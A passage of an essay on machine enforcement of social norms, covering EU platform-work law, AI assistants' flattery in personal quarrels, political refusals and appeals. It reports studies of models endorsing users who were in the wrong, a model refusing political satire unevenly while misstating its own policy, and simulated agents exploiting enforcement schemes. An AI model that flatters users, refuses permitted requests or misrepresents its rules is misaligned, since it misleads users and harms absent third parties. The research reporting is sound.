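Unions can bargain over the software. The Teamsters' contract with the delivery company UPS says the company can't dismiss a driver solely on the basis of GPS data unless the driver was dishonest. The software still tracks drivers, but a person has to find other evidence and defend the dismissal to the union.

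### The EU's requirement of a human decision

The European Union's Platform Work Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), applies a similar principle to people who work through apps. Only a human may decide to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account, though software can still flag it. The company must give written reasons for the decision, and the worker can ask for a review. The staff who oversee the system must have the authority to override it, and the company may not punish them for doing so.

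The directive also protects some of the conditions that coworkers need to form their own norms. Companies must consult workers' representatives before changing their systems and must give workers a private channel for talking to each other. They may not process data about workers' emotional or psychological state.

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write these rules into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline, according to *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026), an article on the Hungarian news site 444. About ten other countries had finished consultations or published plans, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had put parts of the directive into effect. Simet and Bacciarelli counted eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, that had not published a draft. *Only four EU countries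 met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* (Stawiska, 2026) reports that unions fear some governments will use the change to weaken existing labour laws.

Drivers in the late countries still have some protection, because EU data protection law already restricts important decisions that software makes alone. The Dutch authority used that law to fine Uber €825 million in August 2026. Warehouse employees also have to rely on data protection law, since the directive covers only platform work.

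A required human decision could still become a formality. An employee who decides 200 flagged cases in an eight-hour shift has 2.4 minutes for each, has probably never met the driver, and gains no goodwill by being lenient. Regulators could check how often these employees reject the software's suggestion. If a platform's staff approved 99% of suspensions even though its software made as many mistakes as the Texas survey suggests, they would not really be deciding the cases.

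## AI assistants as judges of everyday conduct

People consult AI assistants about their own conduct voluntarily, whereas employers choose the software that monitors their staff. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) sampled conversations with the company's assistant, Claude, from March and April 2026. In about 6% of them, people wanted advice on what to do in their own lives, and 12% of those conversations were mainly about relationships. An assistant can't fine or dismiss the people it discusses, but its opinion may affect whether someone apologises, complains or retaliates.

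### One quarrel, two conversations

Suppose Leila cancels an hour before her friend Tess's birthday dinner, and Tess sends her an angry message. Leila tells an AI assistant that she was exhausted and that Tess overreacted. If the assistant replies that Leila was right to look after herself, Leila has less reason to apologise, and Tess's message loses much of its force as a sanction.

Tess may consult the same assistant and write that Leila has let her down three times this year. If the assistant replies that Leila is selfish and that Tess deserves better, Tess may end the friendship. The assistant can therefore weaken a sanction against its user or make the user's own sanctions harsher.

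An AI assistant asked to judge a dispute between two people over cancelled plans has only what one of them typed. A mutual friend might also take sides, but she might remember earlier cancellations, could ask the other person what happened, and has to get along with both of them afterwards.

Suppose friends side with whoever is asking in 40% of quarrels, while the assistant does so in 80%. If Leila and Tess quarrel and ask separately, and the answers are independent, friends will tell both they were right 16% of the time, and the assistant will do so 64% of the time. In Hadfield and Weingast's model, people need a shared answer about what counts as wrong, but an assistant that agrees with everyone gives each person their own answer instead.

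### How often assistants take the user's side

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured what they call social sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to endorse users' actions and self-image more than other people would. It can occur even when a model contradicts the user, as when it tells someone who admits doing something wrong that they did what was right for them.

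The researchers gave 11,587 queries to 11 models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. They calculated how often each model endorsed what the user had done or planned to do, leaving out replies that took no clear position. Overall, the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did, which appears to mean 49 percentage points.

- On 3,027 general requests for advice, people endorsed the action in 39% of cases, and the models' average was 48 points higher.
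- The models endorsed the user in 51% of 2,000 disputes from r/AmITheAsshole, a subreddit where people describe a conflict and others vote on who was in the wrong. Voters had blamed the writer in every one.
- On 6,560 statements about potentially harmful acts, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto one's work, the models endorsed the act 47% of the time.

In the second set, the human figure is zero because the researchers selected only posts that voters had condemned. Even an impartial judge who sometimes disagreed with Reddit would score above zero. But disagreeing on half the posts is a lot when the consensus is clear, and the result held when the researchers used judgements from paid online workers instead.

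### What flattery does to apologies

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four quarrels adapted from Reddit posts where voters had blamed the writer, then read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict and discussed it over eight rounds with a model whose replies either supported them or expressed disapproval.

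| Effect of endorsement, compared with criticism | First imagined quarrels | Second imagined quarrels | Real conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right | 62% higher | 43% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to make amends | 28% lower | 21% lower | 10% lower |

For real conflicts, the drop in willingness to make amends was about half a point on a seven-point scale. Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the quarrel, and 75% of those who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an endorsement.

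Labelling replies as AI-generated would probably not reduce their influence much. In one experiment, participants who believed a person had written the reply trusted it more than those who believed an AI had, but it influenced both groups' judgements about equally. A warmer tone made no difference to those judgements either. One possible explanation for the replies' influence is that the endorsing ones were less likely to mention the other person's point of view.

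Participants nevertheless rated the endorsing replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and were 13% more likely to want to use a flattering adviser again. They often described the flattering models as fair or objective. A company that trains its models to earn good ratings may therefore train them to flatter.

The experiments compared endorsement with disapproval and had no neutral condition, so they can't show how much flattery discouraged apologies and how much criticism encouraged them. The researchers had found that people often took neutral replies as approval. In the real conflicts, nobody heard the other party's side, and some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. An assistant that urged every user to make amends would harm users whose partners mistreat them.

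### Newer models and real conversations

The models that Cheng and colleagues tested are now several generations old. In its 2026 study, Anthropic used software to check conversations with newer models for sycophancy, and found it in 9% of all conversations about personal guidance and 25% of those about relationships. Claude sometimes agreed outright that the other person was in the wrong, or helped users read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness.

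The 25% is not comparable with the 51% for Reddit disputes, because Anthropic's measure also counted excessive praise and giving way under pressure, and not all of the Anthropic users had done something that others condemned.

Users who push back may be more likely to get a favourable verdict. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations where the user pushed back and 9% of those where the user didn't. Users also pushed back more often about relationships than about other subjects. If Leila's assistant first suggests that she apologise, she can add more details in her own favour and ask again.

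Anthropic created artificial conversations that contained this kind of pressure and used them to train later models. It then had those models continue from the opening parts of real conversations in which earlier versions had flattered the user. In this test, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about relationships half as often as Opus 4.6. The test was deliberately difficult, so it doesn't show that the 25% rate in ordinary use also halved. Anthropic also can't be sure that the new training caused the improvement, because much else changed between the models.

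*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. It looked for exchanges that could lead users to form false beliefs, make moral judgements that weren't really their own, or act against their values. Severe cases of each kind made up fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. Roughly 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed at least a moderate risk.

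In some of the severe cases, Claude passed moral judgment on people who weren't there to give their side. It called partners "toxic" or "narcissistic", assigned percentages of blame and told users to leave. Users had usually asked for these verdicts and rarely challenged them.

Claude also wrote complete messages for users to send to partners and relatives. Some users sent them and later regretted it, for example because the words had not felt like their own. Sharma and colleagues found signs that users had acted against their values in only 0.018% of conversations, but they could detect this only if the user mentioned it in the same conversation. Users rated conversations with a moderate or severe risk more favourably than average, which fits the preference for flattery in the experiments.

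### Advice as an excuse

An assistant's approval could also change how other people treat the user. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025) tested whether following selfish advice reduces punishment. Some participants chose whether to keep 100 points or to keep 60 and give 40 to a charity that offset carbon emissions. Before choosing, they received written advice from GPT-4, a person or no one.

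Another 633 people then learned what each participant had chosen and what kind of advice the participant had received. These evaluators could spend up to 20 of their own points on punishment, and each point spent took three from the participant. On average, they spent 5.41 points punishing a selfish choice made without advice, 4.34 if the advice had been selfish, and 6.12 if the participant had ignored advice to share.

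Selfish advice therefore reduced the punishment by about a fifth. The punishment was no different whether the advice came from a person or an AI, although evaluators held participants more responsible for a selfish choice when they had followed an AI's advice. If the result carries over to ordinary quarrels, Leila's friends may be more forgiving when she explains that an assistant told her cancelling was fine. They might be less forgiving if they knew how she had described the evening, or that she had argued until the assistant agreed. The experiment didn't test this, because participants received advice without asking for it and evaluators didn't read its text.

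### Whose norms the assistant applies

To train a model to disagree with users, a developer needs some standard for when users are wrong. Reducing flattery therefore gives the developer's choice of norms more influence.

Developers publish some of these choices. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) set three goals: making models useful to users and developers, preventing serious harm, and protecting the company from "legal and reputational harm". OpenAI has also explained why its models follow instructions from the company, developers and users instead of pursuing their own idea of what benefits humanity. OpenAI said that training them to decide which instructions were good for society would mean "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

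If Leila is the user, the model should therefore generally follow her instructions, within the limits that OpenAI and the app's developer set. Tess gives the model no instructions, so it can take her interests into account only through OpenAI's own goals. Those goals include preventing serious harm to users and other people, but a ruined birthday dinner may not count as serious harm.

Anthropic's rules for Claude, which it calls a constitution, include being honest and preserving users' autonomy. When Anthropic trained Claude against sycophancy, it automated part of the evaluation. Claude wrote two replies to each artificial conversation, and another copy of Claude graded how well they followed the constitution.

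Written rules can't cover every quarrel, and models also absorb norms from their training text and from people who rate their answers. Leibo and colleagues compare these raters to jurors, because a company can tell them to apply its instructions and set aside their own opinions. If a company instead trains on ordinary users' approval, it gives weight to the user but none to the person the user is complaining about.

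### Political refusals and state pressure

Governments may influence the norms too. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) describes March 2026 tests of ten models from six companies. Researchers asked the models to write protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and institutions in ten places. Five of the places, including China, Saudi Arabia and Thailand, actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities, while the other five, including Chile, Japan and the United States, do not.

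The models refused 34% of the requests about places with restrictive laws and 14% of the other requests. The researchers sent all the requests from Australia, where none of those laws applied. One of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet models refused all five requests for a flyer criticising China's president, Xi Jinping, but wrote all five flyers about Donald Trump. One of its refusals included the claim that it did not make such material about any political leader.

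An AI assistant's refusal can itself be a mild sanction. An Australian who asks for a joke mocking Thailand's king and is refused may learn that such jokes are improper, although they are legal in Australia.

The tests don't show that any government asked for these refusals. The Oversight Board notes that the cause could be the training data, safety training, deliberate restrictions or some combination. Local law doesn't easily explain why the same Claude model refused 47.5% of requests about Taiwan, which has strong protections for speech. Some replies cited danger to protesters, which is a reasonable concern for a user in Bangkok but doesn't explain refusing to write a limerick for a user in Sydney.

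### How far assistants agree with each other

If millions of people consult the same few models, local differences in norms could shrink. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (2026) lists "belief homogenization" and "normative centralization" among the dangers of AI. The gossips in one village may all be wrong about a neighbor, but gossips in the next village can disagree with them. By contrast, a change to a popular model could alter its verdicts everywhere at once.

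The evidence so far is mixed on whether AI assistants behave alike. Cheng and colleagues found sycophancy across models from many companies, so assistants seem to share a tendency to favour the user. But they differed sharply in the Oversight Board's tests. For the flyers and limericks, the Claude Sonnet model refused 59% of requests about restrictive places and 16% of the others. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick refused 30% and 0%, and xAI's Grok 4 Fast refused none. When the researchers demanded a yes-or-no answer on whether Turkey's president had done a good job, the Claude model declined to choose and Grok answered "No".

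Agreement on politics also does not reliably predict agreement about everyday conduct, such as cancelling a dinner. Both studies used English, and the participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments lived in the United States. The studies therefore do not show whether users in Jakarta and Chicago would receive the same verdict on the same quarrel, or whether that verdict would match their neighbours' views.

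### Should machines sanction people?

Leibo and colleagues observe that machines already sanction people by refusing a request, challenging its premise or criticising the user. Because people also sanction machines, for instance by rating an answer badly, the researchers call the arrangement bidirectional sanctioning. They suggest that an artificial teacher could plausibly teach children how to behave by correcting disruptive pupils, as long as it chose the right occasions and severity.

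Leibo and colleagues argue for allowing some sanctions because users also learn norms from a chatbot's silence. Suppose someone sends extremist jokes to a companion chatbot, at first only to see how it reacts. The user may conclude that such jokes are acceptable if the chatbot ignores them, or normal if it joins in. They therefore suggest that companion chatbots should reflect wider social norms as well as their user's preferences, and should lightly sanction breaches, for example by pointing out that a remark could hurt others.

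They see the main danger as control over what machines penalize. A government could require every chatbot to rebuke impolite users, which they find dystopian. They also cite the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who argued that democratic governments may legitimately try to change norms, as in campaigns against smoking, if nobody ends up worse off.

Machines also lack context. For instance, software often rates drag queens' posts as toxic because they playfully use words that would be insults elsewhere. Leibo and colleagues propose letting each community adapt its own copy of a shared model. The copy would learn from how members react to it and to each other, and people who disliked one community's standards could join another.

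This would give people without technical skills some influence over the machine's norms, but the paper acknowledges weaknesses. An extremist group could adapt a model too. Members may leave the tedious work of correcting the model to others, as free riders do in a public goods game. People also can't easily leave a community if their friends are there.

Even a well-adapted model may be a poor guide to what a user's friends expect. Leibo and colleagues point out that a chatbot's answer, unlike a social media feed, doesn't show what the user's friends think. In Bicchieri's account, a norm depends on such expectations. An assistant can give Leila reasons to apologise, but it can't tell her whether her friends expect an apology unless it can predict their reactions.

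### Agents that support local norms

Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Building AI for the Democratic Matrix*, want AI agents to make such predictions. They focus mainly on agents that act for people, for example by choosing suppliers or hiring staff. These agents need what they call normative competence, the ability to notice sanctions, work out which behaviour caused them and adjust what they do next.

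The formal test compares the agent with one that already knows what each community punishes. The agent is competent if it does nearly as well on average across many communities. It can't always do equally well, because when the only way to discover a rule is to break it, the agent has to be punished before it learns the rule.

A competent agent might still break rules whenever it could do so undetected. Hadfield and colleagues therefore add normative compliance, which means following the community's rules even when nobody would punish a breach.

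They also want agents to help punish others. Suppose buyer B in Hadfield and Weingast's market lets an agent choose suppliers by price and quality alone. The agent keeps buying from a seller who cheats buyer A, so A's boycott fails and the cheating continues. If agents that never joined boycotts replaced many human customers, sellers would have less reason to behave well.

Deciding what deserves a boycott is harder. An AI agent might have to decide whether to drop a supplier whose salesperson insults a racial group, or one that a local politician wants to punish for opposing his re-election. Hadfield and colleagues propose settling these questions through new institutions, such as citizens' assemblies or juries chosen through democratic procedures instead of by AI developers. These would write standards, supply examples and answer agents' questions as cases arose.

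Agents could also abuse a system of mutual enforcement. In simulations with language models, misaligned agents exploited simple enforcement schemes to gain an advantage over competitors, even though nobody had trained or prompted them to. Schemes that tracked each agent's reliability and increased penalties for repeated misbehaviour were harder to exploit.

Customers could still punish sellers under the proposal, but they could lose some of their power to withhold punishment. If the institution condemned the seller, a compliant agent would enforce even the lopsided rule that B refused to support, and B might never learn that a boycott took place. Hadfield and colleagues do want agents to report the likely consequences of following or breaking a norm, and to distinguish deliberate challenges to a norm from mistakes. If B could also tell the agent to stay out of a boycott, and the institution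 counted such refusals, B would keep some power to withhold punishment.

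## When people accept sanctions from machines

People can still resist an enforcer that doesn't need their help, as the Arab users did when they wrote in a script that Facebook's software couldn't read. People who accept a sanction don't resist it, so whoever runs an automated enforcer has good reason to seek acceptance. People may accept a sanction because the rule serves them, but also because of how the sanction is delivered.

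### Why people accept decisions that go against them

The psychologist Tom Tyler argues that people obey an authority largely because they see it as legitimate, meaning that it is entitled to decide and ought to be obeyed. In his theory, legitimacy depends heavily on procedural justice, the perceived fairness of how the authority reaches a decision. Court Review's *Special Issue on Procedural Fairness* sets out four things that Tyler says people expect:

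- Voice: they can give their side of the story.
- Neutrality: the authority applies its rules consistently and without bias, and is open about how it decides.
- Respect: the authority treats them with dignity and protects their rights.
- Trustworthiness: the authority sincerely tries to help, and shows this by listening and giving reasons.

People who believe they got these things are more willing to accept losing. *Voice, Control, and Belonging* (MacCoun, 2005) describes how New Jersey officials in the 1980s introduced quick arbitration hearings for small car-accident claims, hoping to relieve the courts. To their surprise, private settlements fell from 92% to 45% of cases, because people who would once have settled now wanted a hearing. They rated telling their side as more important than winning or saving money.

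Tyler and his colleague Allan Lind think people treat a procedure as a sign of their standing in a group, and that an official who listens shows them they count. In *Revisiting the Instrumentality of Voice*, Hildreth, Moore and Blader (2014) offer a more self-interested explanation, that people who have a say expect to get what they want. If Tyler and Lind are right, an automated appeal that invites everyone to explain themselves but hardly ever changes a decision might keep winning acceptance for years, whereas Hildreth and colleagues' explanation implies that it should stop working once users learn how rarely appeals succeed.

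Accepting a decision is also different from complying with it. MacCoun reports a survey of Californians who had dealt with the police or courts. Trust in the authorities (standardised coefficient 0.46) and fair treatment (0.32) predicted acceptance far better than a fair outcome did (0.09). All three predicted compliance only weakly (0.12, 0.06 and 0.07), perhaps because fear of punishment can make people comply with a decision they reject. When software takes a fine straight from someone's account, the fine is collected whether or not the person fears punishment, so acceptance matters mainly for what they do next.

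A fair procedure does less to make people accept a decision when they already know the right answer. In experiments by Linda Skitka and a colleague, people with independent evidence that a defendant was innocent thought a conviction was unfair no matter how well the trial was run. Procedure mattered more when the case was ambiguous. Many automated decisions are ambiguous to the people they affect. For example, a rejected job applicant can rarely see who else applied.

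### What rule-breakers do next

*Procedural Justice and Self Governance on Twitter* (Katsaros, Tyler and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 10,487 people who had recently broken one of Twitter's rules and tracked their violations for the next 90 days. People who felt Twitter had treated them fairly were less likely to break its rules again, after allowing for past violations. The relationship was weak (coefficient −0.05).

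Only 1.6% of these people said they had wanted to harm someone. Nearly a third had thought their tweet was appropriate, and 10% didn't know Twitter had rules. An explanation could help many of them learn the rule, whether or not it changed their view of Twitter.

Katsaros and colleagues cite an earlier Facebook experiment by Tyler and other researchers. After Facebook removed their posts, randomly chosen users received a message about its rules and the fairness of its procedures. They later broke the rules less often than users who received no message. The experiment is better evidence of cause and effect than the Twitter survey, but it is also a warning, because the message improved behaviour without making the procedures any fairer.

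Shagun Jhaver, Amy Bruckman and Eric Gilbert examined 32 million Reddit posts in a 2019 study. Users who received an explanation for a removal were less likely to have later posts removed. Explanations from human moderators had no significant advantage over explanations from bots.

More recent data from Reddit show higher compliance after removals by bots than after removals by human moderators. *Who, Why, and How* (Zhou, Young and colleagues, 2026) followed 9.3 million users after 11.8 million removals between 2021 and 2025. The researchers counted users as compliant if they neither sharply reduced their posting nor kept having posts removed. On a scale from 0 to 1, compliance was 0.045 higher after a removal by a bot than after one by a moderator's personal account, and 0.078 higher than after one by a shared account for the whole moderation team. The researchers suggest that people take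 a bot's decision less personally, and that a shared account leaves them with no identifiable person to appeal to.

Part of the gap may exist because bots remove different kinds of content. About 73% of bot removals concerned formatting or the user's account, such as its being too new, compared with 29% of removals by personal accounts. Someone with a new account can comply by waiting. The gap remained within each type of violation and was largest for harmful or illegal content, but moderators may have handled the worst cases of each type themselves. The data also don't show whether users accepted a rule or learned how to get past the filter.

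Zhou and colleagues found that longer explanations for content removals were associated with more repeat violations, especially when the content was removed as harmful. Moderators may write more to people who cause more trouble, so the longer explanations may not have caused the repeat violations.

### Does it matter who decides?

Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, showed 93 American Facebook users four moderation decisions each, about posts that people tended to disagree on. The researchers chose at random whether to say that Facebook had removed the post. They also varied whether they attributed the decision to a paid contractor, an algorithm, an expert panel or a jury of users. Participants rated the decision-maker on five questions about qualities such as trust and fairness, for a total of up to 25 points.

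Expert panels scored about 1.8 points higher than algorithms and 1.7 points higher than juries, which the researchers had expected to do best. Agreement with the decision mattered more, as each step up in agreement added about 1.9 points. Half of the participants named the algorithm the most impartial of the four, but a third named it the least trustworthy.

Katsaros and colleagues, by contrast, found that Twitter users' sense of fairness depended more on how Twitter had treated them than on whether they agreed with the decision. This may be because the users had experienced the procedure themselves, while Pan's participants were onlookers who read a short description of it and had little to judge except the outcome. But the Twitter users rated the procedure's parts and its overall fairness in the same survey, so anger about a removal may have lowered all their ratings.

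### What job seekers want from an appeal

People might value an appeal because it corrects mistakes, or because it shows that someone will listen. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt tried to separate these motives in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026). They asked 1,919 American job seekers to choose eight times between two hiring systems whose features varied at random.

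| Change to the hiring system | Increase in the chance that applicants chose it |
|---|---|
| Cutting wrongful rejections from 30% to 10% of qualified applicants | 28.5 percentage points |
| Having a human make the final decision | 27.2 points |
| Human review after a rejection | 15.6 points |
| The option of a human evaluation from the start | 12.9 points |
| A meaningful explanation | 12.8 points |
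| An independent bias audit | 6.8 points |

Applicants didn't value an appeal more when errors were more common. The results rule out a change of more than three percentage points between a system that wrongly rejects 10% of qualified applicants and one that wrongly rejects 30%. If applicants had cared only about correcting errors, they should have valued an appeal more at the higher rate. For example, an appeal that corrects half of all wrongful rejections would help five in every 100 qualified applicants at the 10% rate and 15 at the 30% rate.

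This fits Tyler and Lind's idea that people value a hearing partly as a sign of respect. Wang and colleagues note other possible reasons. Applicants may have doubted that appeals would work in a system that made many mistakes, or taken the offer of an appeal as a sign that the system was more accurate than its stated error rate suggested. The choices were also hypothetical, and the appeals involved no effort or delay.

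Applicants may not have thought much about what the human could do. They preferred a system in which AI advised a human to one in which AI screened applicants first, but by just three percentage points. Only the advisory system lets a person see the applications that AI would reject, yet the preference for it did not grow as wrongful rejections became more common. An employer could therefore win some goodwill by adding a human who has little power to correct mistakes.

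### Lower pay without complaint

*Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in the video game Minecraft in which people accepted less money from a machine. The researchers hired 382 players to make an iron pickaxe in three ten-minute rounds. After each round, a manager rated the worker as a beginner, intermediate or advanced, and these ratings paid 0, 20 and 50 cents respectively.

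Human managers paid workers an average of 29 cents a round. An AI that followed rules about how quickly workers progressed paid 18 cents, but its workers did not rate their treatment as significantly less fair or report significantly less motivation. When workers received a lower rating than they had given themselves, their sense of fairness fell sharply under human managers and much less under this AI.

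When human managers received the AI's recommendations but delivered the ratings themselves, workers' sense of fairness again depended strongly on the rating. Dong and colleagues think people are less inclined to see disrespect in a machine's decision. Perceived fairness and motivation both fell, however, when a second AI, trained on people's assessments of gameplay videos, paid only 11 cents.

The experiment had no objectively correct rating, so it doesn't prove that the first AI underpaid anyone. The human managers may have been generous, since they rated workers as advanced 46% of the time, while only 31% of workers had described themselves that way. Still, the workers' own ratings would have earned them about 28 cents a round, which is far closer to what the human managers paid than to what the first AI paid. The study was also too small to rule out a modest loss of perceived fairness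 under the first AI.

These workers accepted lower pay without any chance to argue with their manager. The appearance of neutrality may have been enough for them to accept it. MacCoun warned in 2005 that people's concern for fair treatment leaves them open to manipulation and exploitation, and software can apply a harsh rule with perfect consistency.

### Appeals in practice

The EU's Digital Services Act gives users at least six months to complain to a platform free of charge. Platforms cannot decide these complaints by software alone, and qualified staff must supervise the decisions. Small companies are exempt.

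The Act sets no minimum time for a person to spend on each complaint. A platform could have software read the complaint and propose an answer, then ask an employee to approve it. Wang and colleagues cite research showing that human reviewers may defer to the recommendations they are supposed to check, and that they can make an automated system less accurate when they intervene. The required human review could therefore add very little, and so could the human approval that the Platform Work Directive requires for suspensions.

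According to the European Commission, users challenged about 165 million moderation decisions in the first two years of the EU's Digital Services Act, and platforms reversed almost 30% of them. Users can also take disputes to independent bodies, whose rulings don't bind the platforms. In the first half of 2025, these bodies overturned 52% of the Facebook, Instagram and TikTok decisions in the cases they closed.

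These overturn rates don't measure how often platforms make mistakes, because users choose which decisions to challenge. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts, 100 of them wrongly. If half of the wronged users complain and 5% of the others do, the platform receives 95 complaints. A perfect reviewer would restore 50 posts, for an overturn rate of 53%. If wronged users lose hope and only a tenth of them complain, the same reviewer would restore 10 posts out of 55, or 18%, though the platform made the same number of mistakes.

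A low rate can also mean that reviewers approve whatever the software decided. The platform could check this by giving independent reviewers a random sample of its removals, including ones that nobody challenged, without telling them the outcome of any appeal.

Platforms have little financial reason to review complaints carefully, since a careful review takes an employee's time and a courteous notice costs little to send, even a million times. *Content Moderation Futures* (Blackwell, 2025) reports on design workshops with 33 moderation professionals from technology companies and civil society. The participants agreed that good moderation should be transparent and accountable, but Blackwell found that companies' incentives conflicted with these goals and led them to spend too little on users' safety.

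Even a careful review usually checks only whether the platform applied its own rule correctly. When Facebook banned posts containing the word "shahid", a user could have received a prompt, polite and well-reasoned answer to an appeal and still lost it. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, argues that good procedure can justify how a company applies its rules, but not its power to write them. He wants public institutions to set binding limits on those rules, and the people affected to have ways of changing them.

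If platforms recorded what people objected to, complaints could help them decide whether to review a removal or the rule behind it. When a user says their post didn't break the rule, the platform should check the post again. But if a thousand users complain that the rule itself is wrong, the platform should reconsider the rule, even if every removal followed it.

### When acceptance is evidence for a rule

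People's acceptance of a rule is evidence that it serves them only if they would be less likely to accept a worse rule. Suppose people accept 90% of the rules that serve them and 60% of those that don't. An observer who thinks a rule is equally likely to be either kind, and then learns that people accept it, should raise the chance that it serves them from 50% to 60%. Now suppose that polite notices and an appearance of neutrality raise the acceptance rates to 95% and 90%. Acceptance is then more common, but it should raise the observer's estimate only to 51%, which makes it almost useless as evidence.

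People also need to be able to refuse. Among the job seekers in Wang and colleagues' study, 7.8% doubted that AI hiring was legitimate but still intended to apply to employers that used it. An employer who looked only at the number of applications would count them as satisfied.

Acceptance is also better evidence when people can compare their treatment with that of others. The Minecraft workers couldn't talk to each other, so those under the first AI had no way to learn that workers with human managers were earning 11 cents more a round. If they had known this and still thought their pay was fair, their acceptance would have been much better evidence.

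Refusal can also be misleading, because people who break a good rule may dislike being fined. In the quiet carriage, the railway would need to ask the passengers who had wanted quiet as well as the callers it had fined. It should also change the rule and the notice at different times. If it made only the notice more polite and complaints per fine halved, it would have no new reason to think that 60 decibels was the right threshold. It would have some reason to think a 65-decibel threshold suited passengers better if they halved after it raised the threshold and left the notice alone.
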